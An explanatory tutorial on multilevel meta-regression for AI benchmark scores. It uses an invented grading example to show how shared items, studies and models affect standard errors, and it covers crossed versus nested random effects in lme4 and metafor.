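# Multilevel meta-regression for AI benchmark results: items, studies, models and training regimes as random effects

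## Why the rows of a benchmark table are not independent

Multilevel meta-regression is a statistical method for drawing conclusions from results that come in groups. Education researchers use multilevel methods for pupils who share a classroom, and medical researchers use them for patients who share a hospital, because members of a group tend to resemble each other. Test results for AI models are grouped too. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks on which people compare models, and a table of benchmark scores usually includes the same questions, models and papers many times. Several hundred scores may therefore amount to fewer independent pieces of evidence, and it is hard to tell how many. Averages and comparisons computed from the scores are only as trustworthy as the estimate of that number.

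### A table of sixteen scores

In this invented example, two research teams test whether AI models can grade schoolchildren's short written answers. Both teams use the same four exam questions, with the same 2,000 pupil answers to each, and report how often the model's grade matched a human's. The first team fine-tunes model A (trains it further on graded examples) and prompts model B (gives it only written instructions). The second team also prompts model B, and it fine-tunes model C.

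| Row | Study | Model | Training regime | Item | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | A | fine-tuned | 1 | 85 |
| 2 | 1 | A | fine-tuned | 2 | 77 |
| 3 | 1 | A | fine-tuned | 3 | 73 |
| 4 | 1 | A | fine-tuned | 4 | 61 |
| 5 | 1 | B | prompted | 1 | 71 |
| 6 | 1 | B | prompted | 2 | 67 |
| 7 | 1 | B | prompted | 3 | 59 |
| 8 | 1 | B | prompted | 4 | 51 |
| 9 | 2 | B | prompted | 1 | 77 |
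| 10 | 2 | B | prompted | 2 | 69 |
| 11 | 2 | B | prompted | 3 | 65 |
| 12 | 2 | B | prompted | 4 | 53 |
| 13 | 2 | C | fine-tuned | 1 | 87 |
| 14 | 2 | C | fine-tuned | 2 | 83 |
| 15 | 2 | C | fine-tuned | 3 | 75 |
| 16 | 2 | C | fine-tuned | 4 | 67 |

An item is a test question or scoring task that several models or studies may share. Here, an item is one exam question together with the answers to grade. A study is the paper or evaluation run that a row comes from. "Model" always means an AI model, and the training regime is how a team fitted the model to the task.

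Rows 1, 5, 9 and 13 share item 1 and each has the highest score in its block of four, while rows 4, 8, 12 and 16 share item 4 and each has the lowest. Rows 5 to 12 share model B across two studies. Rows 1 to 8 share a study, so they also share one team's prompt wording and its code for extracting a grade from the model's reply. Such choices affect scores. Model B averages 62 in study 1 and 66 in study 2 on the same items and under the same regime.

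Item, study, model and training regime are grouping factors, variables whose members each contribute several rows. Rows that share a member form a cluster. Row 5 belongs to the clusters for item 1, study 1, model B and the prompted regime.

### What a standard error takes for granted

A regression is a formula that predicts an outcome from one or more variables, called predictors. With the training regime as the only predictor, the best-fitting formula for the sixteen rows is 64 points, plus 12 if the team fine-tuned the model. The 64 is the average of the eight prompted rows, and the 12 is the difference between that average and the fine-tuned average of 76.

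Two other teams with other models and items would have found a somewhat different gap. The standard error estimates how much the gap would typically vary over such repetitions. A 95% confidence interval is roughly the estimate plus or minus two standard errors, and over many repetitions, 95% of these intervals would contain the true value. For the 12-point gap, the textbook formula gives a standard error of 4.5 points and an interval from 2.3 to 21.7.

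That formula divides the scatter of the scores by the square root of the number of rows, so it treats every row as new information. This is correct if the rows are independent. *Independence and generalizability in linguistics* (Winter and Grice, 2021) defines two observations as independent if knowing where one lies relative to the population mean gives no information about the other. The sixteen rows are clearly not independent by this definition. Someone who had seen only that model A did badly on item 4 could correctly predict that model C did worse on that item than on its other items.

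Software treats rows as independent unless the analyst supplies the grouping factors, because the scores alone don't show what the rows share. Independence also simplifies the arithmetic, since the variance of a sum of independent quantities is the sum of their variances. Winter and Grice point out that nearly all the procedures linguists commonly use assume independence, including chi-square tests, and that newer machine-learning methods such as random forests also give biased results on grouped data.

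Winter and Grice illustrate this with 28 data points and a downward-sloping line. Ordinary regression is fine if 28 different people supplied the points. But if only four people did, the sample size for people is 4, and when Winter and Grice let each person have a separate line, the interval around the average slope becomes drastically wider, even though the data are the same. The earlier interval was narrow only because the analysis ignored how much people differ.

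Evaluations of language models easily produce the same pattern, because a researcher can send one model any number of prompts. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, compares a model queried with 40 prompts in one session to a participant who reads 40 sentences. Each provides 40 observations but only one cluster. Lin distinguishes the unit of observation (a single response), the unit that the researcher independently samples or manipulates (the model, in a comparison of models) and the level at which the researcher draws the conclusion. Biologists and psychologists use the term pseudoreplication for analysing single responses as if they were independent participants. The problem can occur in small datasets too. Benito-Santos, Ghajari and Fresno (2025), in *Robust Estimation of Population-Level Effects in Repeated-Measures NLP Experimental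 Designs*, tested language models on detecting sexism in English and Spanish tweets. The 36 scores for models trained on a single language came from only six models, each tested under six conditions.

Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017) note in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* that the standard analysis of brain-imaging data is right when every participant sees a completely different set of stimuli. Benchmarks are at the opposite extreme, because they are designed to put the same questions to every model.

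### Fixed effects, random effects and the intraclass correlation

The usual remedy is to write the groups into the specification, the statistical model that the analyst fits to the data. For the table of grades it might read:

score = β₀ + β₁ × fine-tuned + (item shift) + (study shift) + (model shift) + leftover error

The coefficient β₁ is a fixed effect. The analyst wants to know its value itself and assumes no distribution over it. The three shifts are random effects. Each moves all the rows in its cluster up or down together. The analyst treats the shifts for the four items, for example, as draws from a distribution and estimates its spread from the data.

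This example combines study, model and regime, treating each block of four rows as one set-up. The overall average is 70. Item 1 averages 80, a shift of +10, and model A in study 1 averages 74, a shift of +4. Row 1's score of 85 is 70 + 10 + 4, plus 1 point left over. The four item shifts are +10, +4, −2 and −12.

A variance component is the estimated variance of one such set of shifts. It is about 88 squared points for items, 53 for set-ups and 2 for the leftover error. The intraclass correlation is the share of the total variance that lies between clusters, so for items it is 88 / (88 + 53 + 2), or 0.62. It is also the expected correlation between two rows that share an item and nothing else. A value of zero would mean that sharing an item makes no difference, and a value of one would mean that a second row on the same item adds no information. Four items provide little data for estimating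 any of this, and two studies provide even less.

The same factor can be fixed in one analysis and random in another. In Winter and Grice's example, a linguist should treat dialect as a fixed effect to compare two particular dialects, and as a random effect to generalise across dialects. In the table of grades, the regime is naturally fixed because the aim is to compare fine-tuning with prompting. However, every prompted row comes from model B, so the 12-point gap could arise because model B is a weak grader, and no change to the regression formula can rule this out.

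### One row per answer, or one row per score

Each score in the table summarises 2,000 separate gradings. Item-level data have one row for every answer a model gave, marked right or wrong, so the example would have 32,000 rows. Pooled data have one row for every reported score, which is generally all that a published paper provides. Item-level data let an analyst see which pupils' answers every model graded wrongly. However, they add no models or studies, and the 32,000 gradings cover only 8,000 pupil answers, each graded four times.

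Pooling results from published papers is the business of meta-analysis. In its common form, a meta-analysis treats the result of study k as the sum of three parts,

dₖ = δ + uₖ + rₖ

where δ is the overall average, uₖ is the amount by which the true value in that study departs from the average, and rₖ is sampling error. The analyst can usually work out the typical size of rₖ beforehand from the number of answers: for a score of 85% on 2,000 answers it is about 0.8 points. A meta-regression adds predictors, such as the training regime or the type of model, to explain why results differ. It becomes multilevel in the sense that matters here when the specification has further random effects, because each paper reports many results and different papers reuse the same items and models. Hardy (2026), in *Autoscoring Anticlimax*, pooled 890 scores for the automatic grading of pupils' answers in this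 way, each row being one model, trained in one way, on one of ten items within a study.

### Clark's two researchers

The mistake of ignoring shared items got its name from the psychologist Herbert Clark's 1973 paper *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, which criticised the statistics then common in psychological research. In its central example, as retold by Benito-Santos and colleagues, two researchers test the same hypothesis, each with a different sample of 20 words, and get statistically significant results that contradict each other. Both researchers analyse their 20 words as though they were the whole population of words, so their significance tests ignore the variation between samples of words, which can be large enough to reverse the finding.

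The psycholinguist Edmund Coleman, whom Westfall and colleagues quote, had raised this problem in the 1960s, writing that many studies of verbal behaviour "have little scientific point" if their conclusions apply only to the words used. The problem still persists. When Westfall and colleagues reviewed 100 randomly chosen brain-imaging experiments, they found 63 in which the researchers used several stimuli and clearly needed to generalise beyond them, and they knew of no primary study in that field with random effects for both participants and stimuli. Yarkoni argues in *The generalizability crisis* that researchers across psychology routinely use random effects for the people in a study, but seldom for the stimuli, tasks or research sites over which they also mean to generalise.

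In *How to deal with 'the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy'*, Raaijmakers and Schrijnemakers (1999) objected to how people applied Clark's argument, which was to run one test across participants and a separate one across items every time. A researcher can control item differences in the design, by matching the words in the two conditions or by rotating them so that each word serves in both. Benchmarks get some of this protection automatically. All four set-ups in the invented table were tested on the same four items, so a hard item lowers fine-tuned and prompted scores alike, and its effect largely cancels out of the gap between them but not out of the average score.

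### These items, or items like them

Whether item differences count as error depends on what the analyst wants to claim. Westfall and colleagues imagine two titles for a paper, both based on the same data. One reports that a brain region responds more to "chair", "house" and "tree" than to "run", "pay" and "speak"; the other reports that it responds more to nouns than to verbs. Almost every researcher would choose the second, but it requires an analysis that allows for other nouns and verbs. The online text *Statistical inferences* calls a conclusion about the observed groups narrow inference, and one that extends to unobserved groups broad inference.

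*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes two targets for AI benchmarks, benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. According to a summary by the trade outlet ExecutiveGov, benchmark accuracy is performance on a fixed set of questions, while generalized accuracy is performance across a broader population of similar questions.

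The choice of which items and set-ups a claim covers can matter more than anything else in the analysis. The overall average in the invented table is 70. If the claim concerns only these four items and four set-ups, the differences among them are facts rather than error. Only the leftover point or so in each row is error, and the 95% interval runs from 69.2 to 70.8. If the claim concerns new items of the same kind, graded by the same four set-ups, the evidence consists of four item averages (80, 74, 68 and 58), and the interval runs from 55 to 85. The textbook formula for sixteen independent rows gives 64 to 76, which is far too wide for the first claim and far too narrow for the second.

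An analyst need not make the broad claim. A school that will use these four exam questions every year needs only the narrow one. A claim about new items also requires some reason to regard the old ones as a fair sample, and benchmark authors rarely draw their questions at random from a defined pool. Generalising to new models is harder still. Lin advises researchers with fewer than five independent models to treat their results as essentially descriptive of the models tested, and adds that generalisation is better supported across items sampled from a defined population of questions. The sixteen rows provide four pieces of evidence about exam questions of this sort. They provide only three about models in general, which is too few to generalise from by Lin's standard.

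## How shared items, studies and models change a standard error

The standard error for grouped rows depends on how much the groups differ, how many there are, how the rows are divided among them and what the analyst is estimating. Shared items make an average score less certain than the textbook formula implies, but they can make a comparison between two models more certain.

### One grouping factor

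Suppose a table has k clusters of m rows each, so N = k × m rows. Each score is the sum of the overall average, a shift shared by all rows in its cluster, and an error specific to that row. Let B be the variance of the shifts (between clusters) and W the variance of the errors (within clusters), and assume all the shifts and errors are independent.

To get the variance of the average score, start with the sum of all N rows. Each cluster's shift enters that sum m times, and multiplying a quantity by m multiplies its variance by m². So the k shifts contribute k × m² × B, while the errors contribute N × W. Turning the sum into an average divides its variance by N², which leaves

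variance of the mean = B/k + W/N

The textbook formula gives (B + W)/N. Dividing the correct variance by this one gives (m × B + W)/(B + W). The intraclass correlation (ICC) is B/(B + W), so the ratio simplifies to

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

The design effect is the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance calculated for independent rows. It rises from 1 when the intraclass correlation (ICC) is 0 to m, the number of rows per cluster, when the ICC is 1. At an ICC of 1, a whole cluster provides only as much information as a single row.

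Suppose 900 scores come from 9 studies, 100 from each, and the ICC is 0.05. The design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95, so the average is about as uncertain as an average of 900/5.95 = 151 independent rows, which is the effective number of rows. The design effect multiplies the variance of the average, so the correct standard error is √5.95, or 2.4, times the naive one, which treats rows as independent. If the scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the naive standard error is 0.50 points and the correct one is 1.22.

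Hardly anyone would notice an ICC of 0.05 in a plot of the scores. It matters here because the formula multiplies it by 99. Collecting more scores from the same studies barely helps:

| Rows | Studies | Rows per study | Design effect | Effective rows | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 9 | 100 | 5.95 | 151 | 1.22 |
| 9,000 | 9 | 1,000 | 50.95 | 177 | 1.13 |
| 900 | 90 | 10 | 1.45 | 621 | 0.60 |

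Nine studies can never provide more than 9/0.05 = 180 effective rows at this ICC, however many scores they report.

The same limit applies when researchers ask a model each question several times, because each question is then a cluster and the repeated answers are its rows. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the example of a benchmark whose questions range evenly from impossible to trivial, so the ICC is one third. Compared with one answer per question, two answers cut the variance of the average score by a third, and four cut it by half. More answers can't cut it by more than two thirds, because the remaining variance comes from the choice of questions.

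Tests for harmful behaviour have clusters too, since they often contain many prompts written from one template. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that with an ICC of 0.1, families of 10 prompts give a design effect of 1.9 and families of 25 give 3.4. With families of 25, the effective number of rows is therefore 29% of the nominal number. Kaur also warns that the effective number is an approximation for variances, and that putting it into an exact formula for counting successes and failures wrongly treats it as a number of real trials.

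Published reports often omit figures a reader needs for the calculation. Kaur cites Anthropic's report on its model Claude 2, which describes 328 prompts with five responses to each. Four prompts drew at least one response worse than a standard refusal. The report does not give the number of such responses among all 1,640, so a reader cannot calculate the rate per response or the ICC.

An analyst who has the rows can compute a cluster-robust standard error without the ICC. For an average, the analyst takes each row's residual (its distance from the average), multiplies the residuals for every pair of rows in the same cluster, adds up the products, divides by N² and adds the result to the naive variance. If residuals in a cluster tend to have the same sign, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. Miller recommends this method for questions that come in groups, and found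 that it could triple the standard error on real benchmarks. *A Practitioner's Guide to Cluster-Robust Inference* (Cameron and Miller, 2015) stresses that the method relies on having many clusters.

### Several grouping factors

Benchmark rows usually belong to several clusters at once. Suppose every study tests every model on every item, so that the table is balanced and the factors are crossed. Each item's shift then appears in an equal share of the rows, and so does each study's and each model's. The earlier argument applies to every factor separately, and the variances add:

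variance of the mean = (item variance / number of items) + (study variance / number of studies) + (model variance / number of models) + (residual variance / number of rows)

*The pigeonhole bootstrap* (Owen, 2007) derives the two-factor version of the formula, including for tables with missing entries. *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (2011) extends it to any number of factors and shows that it also holds for nested factors, where some components are zero.

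In the invented table of sixteen grading scores, the variance components were 88 for items, 53 for set-ups (each a combination of study, model and regime) and 2 for leftover error. With four items and four set-ups, the variance of the overall average is 88/4 + 53/4 + 2/16, or about 35. Only the last term depends on the number of rows. The standard error is 5.9 points, compared with a naive estimate of 2.7 that treats the sixteen scores as independent.

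How much the standard error falls with ten times as many rows depends on how they are collected. Grading every item ten times could at best remove the last term, leaving a standard error of 5.9. Using 40 items would reduce it to 3.9, and using 40 set-ups would reduce it to 4.8. Even with unlimited items, the four set-ups would leave a standard error of 3.6 points.

Real tables also contain interactions. A chemistry item may suit one model better than the item's general difficulty and the model's general strength predict. The formula then gains a term for item-by-model variance, divided by the number of item-model pairs. In educational measurement, this way of splitting up variance is called generalizability theory. Researchers use it to plan studies by estimating the components from a first set of data, then putting other numbers of items or raters into the formula to see how large the error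 would be. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models to rate language learners' replies, does this for prompts, models and repeated runs. There, differences in how models rank the replies count as error only if the researcher wants to generalise beyond the models used.

If every study in a table used the same scoring method, the method affects every row alike, so no variance component measures its effect and averaging doesn't reduce it. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) distinguishes items, prompt variants and repeated runs, whose contributions shrink with averaging, from fixed design choices such as the scoring method or the sampling temperature (a setting that controls how random a model's output is). Researchers can average over several such designs or report how much the result changes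 when they vary the design.

Cluster-robust standard errors also have a crossed version, which MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022) describe for two factors in *Cluster-Robust Inference*. The calculation adds the products for rows that share an item to those for rows that share a study, then subtracts the products for rows that share both, which would otherwise count twice. They say the theory is harder than for one factor and still developing.

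### The sample size of a coefficient

A meta-regression is mainly used to estimate coefficients, and the sample size for a coefficient can be much smaller than the number of rows in the table. Suppose the 900 scores now come from ten studies of 90 rows each. Five studies let the models reason step by step before giving a grade, and five asked for the grade immediately. The ICC is still 0.05 and the standard deviation is still 15 points, so B is 11.25 and W is 213.75.

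Every row in a study has the same protocol. The estimated effect of reasoning is a difference between two averages, each over 5 studies and 450 rows, and the variances of the two averages add up:

2 × (B/5 + W/450) = 2 × (2.25 + 0.475) = 5.45

The standard error is therefore 2.3 points. If the studies with reasoning score 3 points higher, the gap is 1.3 standard errors, which chance differences between studies could easily produce. In the naive analysis, the variance is 2 × 225/450 = 1 and the standard error is 1.0, so the same gap is three standard errors, and most researchers would report it with confidence. Unlimited rows from the same ten studies would only reduce the correct standard error to 2.1, whereas spreading the 900 rows over twenty studies would reduce it to 1.8.

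If a predictor is constant within each cluster, its sample size is essentially the number of clusters, so one regression can have several sample sizes. When 9 studies each test the same 10 models on the same 10 items, the sample size is 9 studies for the coefficient of a study's protocol, 10 items for that of an item's subject and 10 models for that of a model's size, but standard software reports 900 observations for all three.

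The economist Brent Moulton made this problem famous by regressing American workers' earnings on features of the state they lived in. Cameron and Miller report that his data covered 18,946 workers but only 49 states, and that the ICC within states was just 0.032. With an average of 387 workers per state, the variance was 13.3 times the naive figure, so the standard errors should have been 3.7 times as large. MacKinnon and colleagues call the cluster the fundamental unit of inference and consider the number of clusters more important to report than the number of rows.

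The design effect for a coefficient depends on the ICC that remains after accounting for the predictors. If differences between studies largely reflect their protocols, adding the protocol to the regression reduces both B and the design effect for the protocol's coefficient.

### Comparisons within a cluster

If all ten studies instead use both protocols, with 45 rows for each, a study with unusually easy material scores higher under both. That shift cancels when the analyst subtracts one protocol's average from the other's. Only the errors remain, so the variance of the estimated effect is 2 × W/450 = 0.95 and the standard error is 0.97, slightly less than the naive 1.00. In general, when every cluster is evenly split between the two sides of a comparison, the correct variance is (1 − ICC) times the naive variance.

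With an ICC of 0.05 this hardly matters, but items often differ a great deal in difficulty. In study 1 of the invented table, model A beat model B by 14, 10, 14 and 10 points on the four items, an average gap of 12. Treating the models' scores as two unrelated sets of four gives a standard error of 6.7 points, because both sets contain the whole spread from easy items to hard ones. The standard error calculated from the four gaps is 1.2 points.

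Miller gives the general formula for two models that answer the same n questions:

paired variance = unpaired variance − 2 × covariance / n

The covariance measures how much the models agree on which questions are hard. If the two models' scores are equally variable and have a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference between their average scores. (Miller's example puts the reduction at a third, but its figures, a variance of 1/12 for each model and a covariance of 1/24, give a half.) Analysts who have scores for individual questions can get this reduction without collecting more data. They can't get it from papers that publish only averages and standard errors, unless the papers also publish the correlation.

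Cameron and Miller's inflation formula covers comparisons between clusters and within them:

1 + (m − 1) × ICC × ρₓ

Here ρₓ is the within-cluster correlation of the predictor. If the predictor is constant within each cluster, ρₓ is 1 and the formula reduces to the ordinary design effect. If the predictor varies independently of the clusters, ρₓ is about zero and the naive standard error is about right. If the predictor is split evenly within every cluster, ρₓ is −1/(m − 1) and the formula becomes 1 − ICC.

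A single coefficient can involve both kinds of comparison. In the invented table, fine-tuned scores were 12 points higher than prompted ones, with a naive standard error of 4.5. Item differences cancel out of this gap, but the regime is constant within each set-up, and there are only four set-ups. The fine-tuned ones average 74 and 78, and the prompted ones 62 and 66. A standard error based on those four averages is 2.8 points. The naive figure is too large here because it wrongly includes item differences, which more than offset its understatement of the set-up differences. The 95% interval based on the four averages is still slightly wider than the naive one, from −0.2 to 24.2, because with so few set-ups an analyst has to multiply the standard error by 4.3 instead of about 2.

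### When the effect varies between clusters

Subtraction removes a shift completely only if the shift is the same on both sides. Suppose the true benefit of step-by-step reasoning varies across the ten studies with a standard deviation of 3 points. A specification can represent this with a random slope, a random effect that lets a predictor's coefficient differ between clusters. The slopes add 3²/10 = 0.9 to the variance of the average benefit, raising it from 0.95 to 1.85.

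| How 900 rows from ten studies compare two protocols | Correct standard error | Naive standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Each study uses one protocol | 2.33 | 1.00 |
| Each study uses both, with the same benefit everywhere | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Each study uses both, with a benefit that varies by 3 points | 1.36 | 1.00 |

The naive standard error is again too small, and adding more rows per study cannot bring the correct standard error below 0.95. If the claim is about studies in general, the number of studies limits precision even when the comparison is made within each study.

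MacKinnon and colleagues give a classroom example of the same problem. A good teacher may help some pupils more than others, so subtracting the class average from every pupil's result removes only part of the teacher's effect, and the pupils' remaining errors are still correlated. They argue that economists' data usually have this problem. Benchmark data probably do too, since a confusing prompt is unlikely to lower every model's score by the same amount.

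Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measured such an effect in benchmarks where one language model acts as the judge of others' answers. The study compared 42 systems, each a model with a particular prompt configuration. A harsh judge does no harm by itself, because it marks all the systems down equally. The trouble comes from judges who favour different systems. For the average of one system relative to the others, the error variance is

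(system-by-item variance / items) + (system-by-judge variance / judges) + (three-way variance / (items × judges)) + (residual variance / rows)

With one judge, adding items does not reduce the second term. Anand reports the effect on reliability, the share of the variance in systems' averages that reflects real differences between them. On MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions, reliability with a single judge cannot exceed 0.60 if the judge comes from a varied panel of nine, or 0.80 if it comes from the six current models on that panel. Based on the full panel of nine, the smallest detectable difference between two systems would be 0.40 to 1.09 points on a five-point scale across four sets of items, even with infinitely many items. Anand found a median improvement of 0.28 in published papers.

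These ceilings depend on the scoring method. When judges chose the better of two answers instead of giving each a mark, the system-by-judge variance almost vanished and the ceiling rose to 0.986. However, the judges favoured whichever answer came first.

### Clusters of unequal size

The formulas so far assume equal clusters, and published papers are nothing like equal. One paper may report five scores and another five hundred. In a simple average over rows, each cluster's shift counts in proportion to its share of the rows, so the shifts contribute B times the sum of the squared shares. With k equal clusters that sum is 1/k. For unequal clusters, the quantity that takes the place of k is

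effective number of clusters = 1 / (sum of squared shares)

Suppose one of nine studies supplies 500 of the 900 rows and the other eight supply 50 each. The large study's share is 5/9 and each of the others has a share of 1/18. The squares of the nine shares add up to 1/3, so the effective number of studies is 3. With the same variances as before, the standard error of the overall average is 2.0 points, compared with 1.22 for nine equal studies and 0.50 for the naive calculation.

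Owen counts the same thing by row. Let ν be the average, over all rows, of the number of rows in a row's cluster, including the row itself. Here ν is 300, even though the average study has 100 rows, because most rows belong to the large study. Replacing m with ν in the design effect gives 1 + 299 × 0.05 = 15.95, and dividing N by ν gives the effective number of clusters. In the film ratings that Netflix released, ν was about 646 for customers and 56,200 for films. By this measure, the more than 100 million ratings are equivalent to ratings spread evenly over roughly 155,000 customers and 1,800 films. Owen also warns that an estimate of B that weights all clusters equally is too small when the largest clusters also have the most variable shifts.

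A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing many new tables from the original one and recording how much the average varies between them. Owen shows that drawing single rows gives roughly the naive variance, so it does not correct for shared items and studies. The pigeonhole bootstrap instead draws whole items and whole studies and keeps the rows that combine a drawn item with a drawn study. It overstates the variance, but only mildly if ν is large for both items and studies and the residual error does not dominate.

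Each coefficient has its own effective number of clusters. MacKinnon and colleagues recommend reporting each cluster's partial leverage, which is its share of the variation in a predictor that the other predictors do not explain. If one of nine equal studies uses a new protocol and the rest use the old one, that study has 89% of the partial leverage for the protocol coefficient. The effective number of clusters for that coefficient, which is one over the sum of the squared shares, is then about 1.3 rather than nine.

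### Why precision weights do not help

Meta-analysts usually weight each row's score by its precision, one over its sampling variance, so a score based on 20,000 answers counts ten times as much as one based on 2,000. This is sensible if sampling error is the only error. But the sampling variance only measures how much a score would change with a fresh set of answers, so it doesn't account for what the row shares with other rows. If a study's clumsy prompt lowers a model's score by five points, it lowers the score in every row from that study by five points, however many answers each score is based on.

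Precision weighting can increase the standard error. If one of the nine studies with 100 rows each graded ten times as many answers per score as the others, precision weights would give it 10/18 of the total weight and the others 1/18 each. These are the same shares as in the unequal table above, so the effective number of studies falls from nine to three. The study shifts alone then produce a standard error of 1.9 points, compared with a total of 1.22 under equal weights.

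The usual random-effects meta-analysis adds a variance for real differences between results before it computes the weights, which makes the weights more equal. But if each row gets its own independent shift, the 900 rows still count as independent evidence, and the standard error stays close to the naive 0.50.

An analyst who includes a random effect for studies assumes that all rows from a study share one shift, however many rows there are. The analyst can then weight each study's average by 1/(B + W/m), where B is the variance between studies, W is the variance within a study, and m is the study's number of rows. In the table where one study supplies 500 rows, this lowers that study's weight from 56% to 14% and the standard error of the average from 2.0 to 1.3. Cameron and Miller caution that such gains depend on describing the correlation within clusters correctly. Cluster-robust standard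 errors avoid that assumption but need many clusters.

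## Choosing between crossed and nested random effects

An analyst who adds random effects for several grouping factors must also specify how the factors relate. Items are nested in studies if each study uses its own test questions, and crossed with studies if several studies share the same questions, because an item's difficulty then affects the results of every study that uses it. Confusing the two means dividing a variance by the wrong number of clusters.

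### Reading the structure from a table of counts

A cross-tabulation counts the rows for every combination of two factors' members. These are the counts for the invented table of sixteen grading scores:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Study 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Fine-tuned | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
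| Prompted | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 8 | 0 |

Items and studies are fully crossed, because every combination has rows. Studies and models are partly crossed, since model B appears in both studies but A and C appear in only one each. Models are nested in training regimes, because each model has rows under only one regime.

Schielzeth and Nakagawa, in *Nested by design*, stress that the way researchers collect the data determines the structure, whatever formula they fit afterwards. They also distinguish natural nesting from nesting by design. A pupil's answer to one exam question could not have been an answer to another, so answers are naturally nested in questions. Models here are nested in regimes only by design, because neither team tried the same model under both regimes.

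Large collections of benchmark results are usually partly crossed. Public test questions appear in many papers, popular models appear in several, and most training regimes can be applied to many models. But each paper covers only a few of the possible combinations, and older papers don't include newer models.

The overlaps let an analyst separate the factors. Model B averaged 62 in study 1 and 66 in study 2, which suggests that study 2's procedure adds 4 points. Model A's 74 in study 1 and model C's 78 in study 2 then look equally good. Without model B, an analyst couldn't tell whether C is a better grader than A or study 2's procedure produces higher scores. Even with model B, the comparison relies on a single shared model and assumes that study 2 raises every model's score equally. Schielzeth and Nakagawa warn that the less balanced a crossed design is, the less precisely an analyst can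 separate its variances.

### Equations and formulas

Two packages for the statistical language R cover most of this work. The package lme4 fits random effects to ordinary data, and metafor fits them to results with known sampling variances. If items and studies are crossed, fully or partly, the score in row r, for item i in study s, is

yᵣ = β₀ + aᵢ + bₛ + eᵣ

where aᵢ is the item's shift, bₛ is the study's shift and eᵣ is the leftover error. The formulas are:

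```
lme4:     score ~ 1 + (1 | item) + (1 | study)
metafor:  random = list(~ 1 | item, ~ 1 | study, ~ 1 | row)
```

The term `1 | item` gives each item its own shift. In metafor, the `row` column, which has a different label on every line, is necessary because the model has no residual error beyond the sampling error unless the analyst adds it.

If items are nested in studies, the equation is

yᵣ = β₀ + bₛ + cᵢₛ + eᵣ

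where cᵢₛ is a separate shift for each combination of item and study:

```
lme4:     score ~ 1 + (1 | study/item)
metafor:  random = ~ 1 | study/item/row
```

In lme4, `(1 | study/item)` is shorthand for `(1 | study) + (1 | study:item)`, as a table of formulas in *Linear mixed model formulation* shows.

If crossed factors also interact, for example because one study's prompt makes some items unusually hard, the equation contains all three shifts:

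yᵣ = β₀ + aᵢ + bₛ + cᵢₛ + eᵣ

```
lme4:     score ~ 1 + (1 | item) + (1 | study) + (1 | study:item)
metafor:  random = list(~ 1 | item, ~ 1 | study/item/row)
```

The nested equation is this one without aᵢ. In nested data, cᵢₛ therefore combines an item's general difficulty with its particular difficulty in that study, and no formula can separate them. Schielzeth and Nakagawa consider this the key difference between the designs. The interaction variance inflates the variance of the nested factor in nested data, but the analyst can estimate it separately in crossed data. If the analyst leaves the interaction out of a crossed model, its variance goes into the residual error.

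Random effects in a multilevel model don't have to form a hierarchy, although the word "multilevel" can suggest that they do. *Models With Multiple Random-effects Terms*, a draft textbook chapter on the lme4 package, traces this impression to books on hierarchical methods and to older software that handled only nested factors easily. lme4 uses the same computations for nested, partly crossed and fully crossed factors.

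### Labels that misstate the structure

The software uses the same computations for crossed and nested effects, so it relies on the labels in the data to group rows. In an example from the lme4 chapter, technicians sampled three casks from each of ten deliveries of a chemical paste, labelled the casks a, b and c, and tested each sample twice. Cask a in one delivery is unrelated to cask a in the next, but the term `(1 | cask)` would treat the data as three casks with 20 tests each, when there were 30 casks with two tests each.

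The same thing happens if two benchmark papers use different questions but both number them 1 to 4. Suppose the data are otherwise laid out like the invented table, with two set-ups per study and an item variance of 88. Each row shares its label with three other rows but its question with only one of them. The estimated item variance therefore falls to about 29, a third of the true value, and the remaining 59 goes into the leftover error. The standard error of the overall average stays about right, because the missing variance is still counted elsewhere. But item differences that should cancel when models are compared now count as noise, so the standard error of the gap between two set-ups in the same study rises from about 1 point to 5.5.

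The opposite mistake is to give one item two labels. If two papers share the same four questions but label them differently, with "item 1" in one and "Q1" in the other, the software counts eight items. The formula `(1 | study/item)` has the same effect even when the labels match. With the variance components from the invented table, the software then divides the item variance by eight instead of four, and the standard error of the overall average comes out too low, at 4.9 points instead of 5.9.

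Schielzeth and Nakagawa recommend giving every member of a nested factor a label that is unique in the whole dataset, so that both software and colleagues can recognise the nesting. A post in the mailing-list thread *"nesting for free" in lme4. Do I have this right?* (2018) also calls this best practice. In benchmark data, an item's label should identify the question itself, not its number in a paper. A model's label should identify the version, since one product name can cover several. Analysts can check their labels by comparing the number of groups that lme4 prints with the number of distinct items, studies and models they believe the table contains. Lin asks researchers to report these counts and the intraclass correlations.

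### What the data must contain to identify an interaction

A random slope is an interaction between a predictor and a grouping factor. Let xᵣ be 1 for a fine-tuned row and 0 for a prompted one. If the benefit of fine-tuning differs between studies, the equation is

yᵣ = β₀ + aᵢ + bₛ + (β₁ + gₛ) × xᵣ + eᵣ

where β₁ is the average benefit and gₛ is the amount by which study s departs from it:

```
lme4:     score ~ x + (1 | item) + (1 + x | study)
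metafor:  mods = ~ x, struct = "GEN",
          random = list(~ x | study, ~ 1 | item, ~ 1 | row)
```

Both formulas also estimate the correlation between a study's shift and its slope. For example, studies with high scores may have less room for fine-tuning to help.

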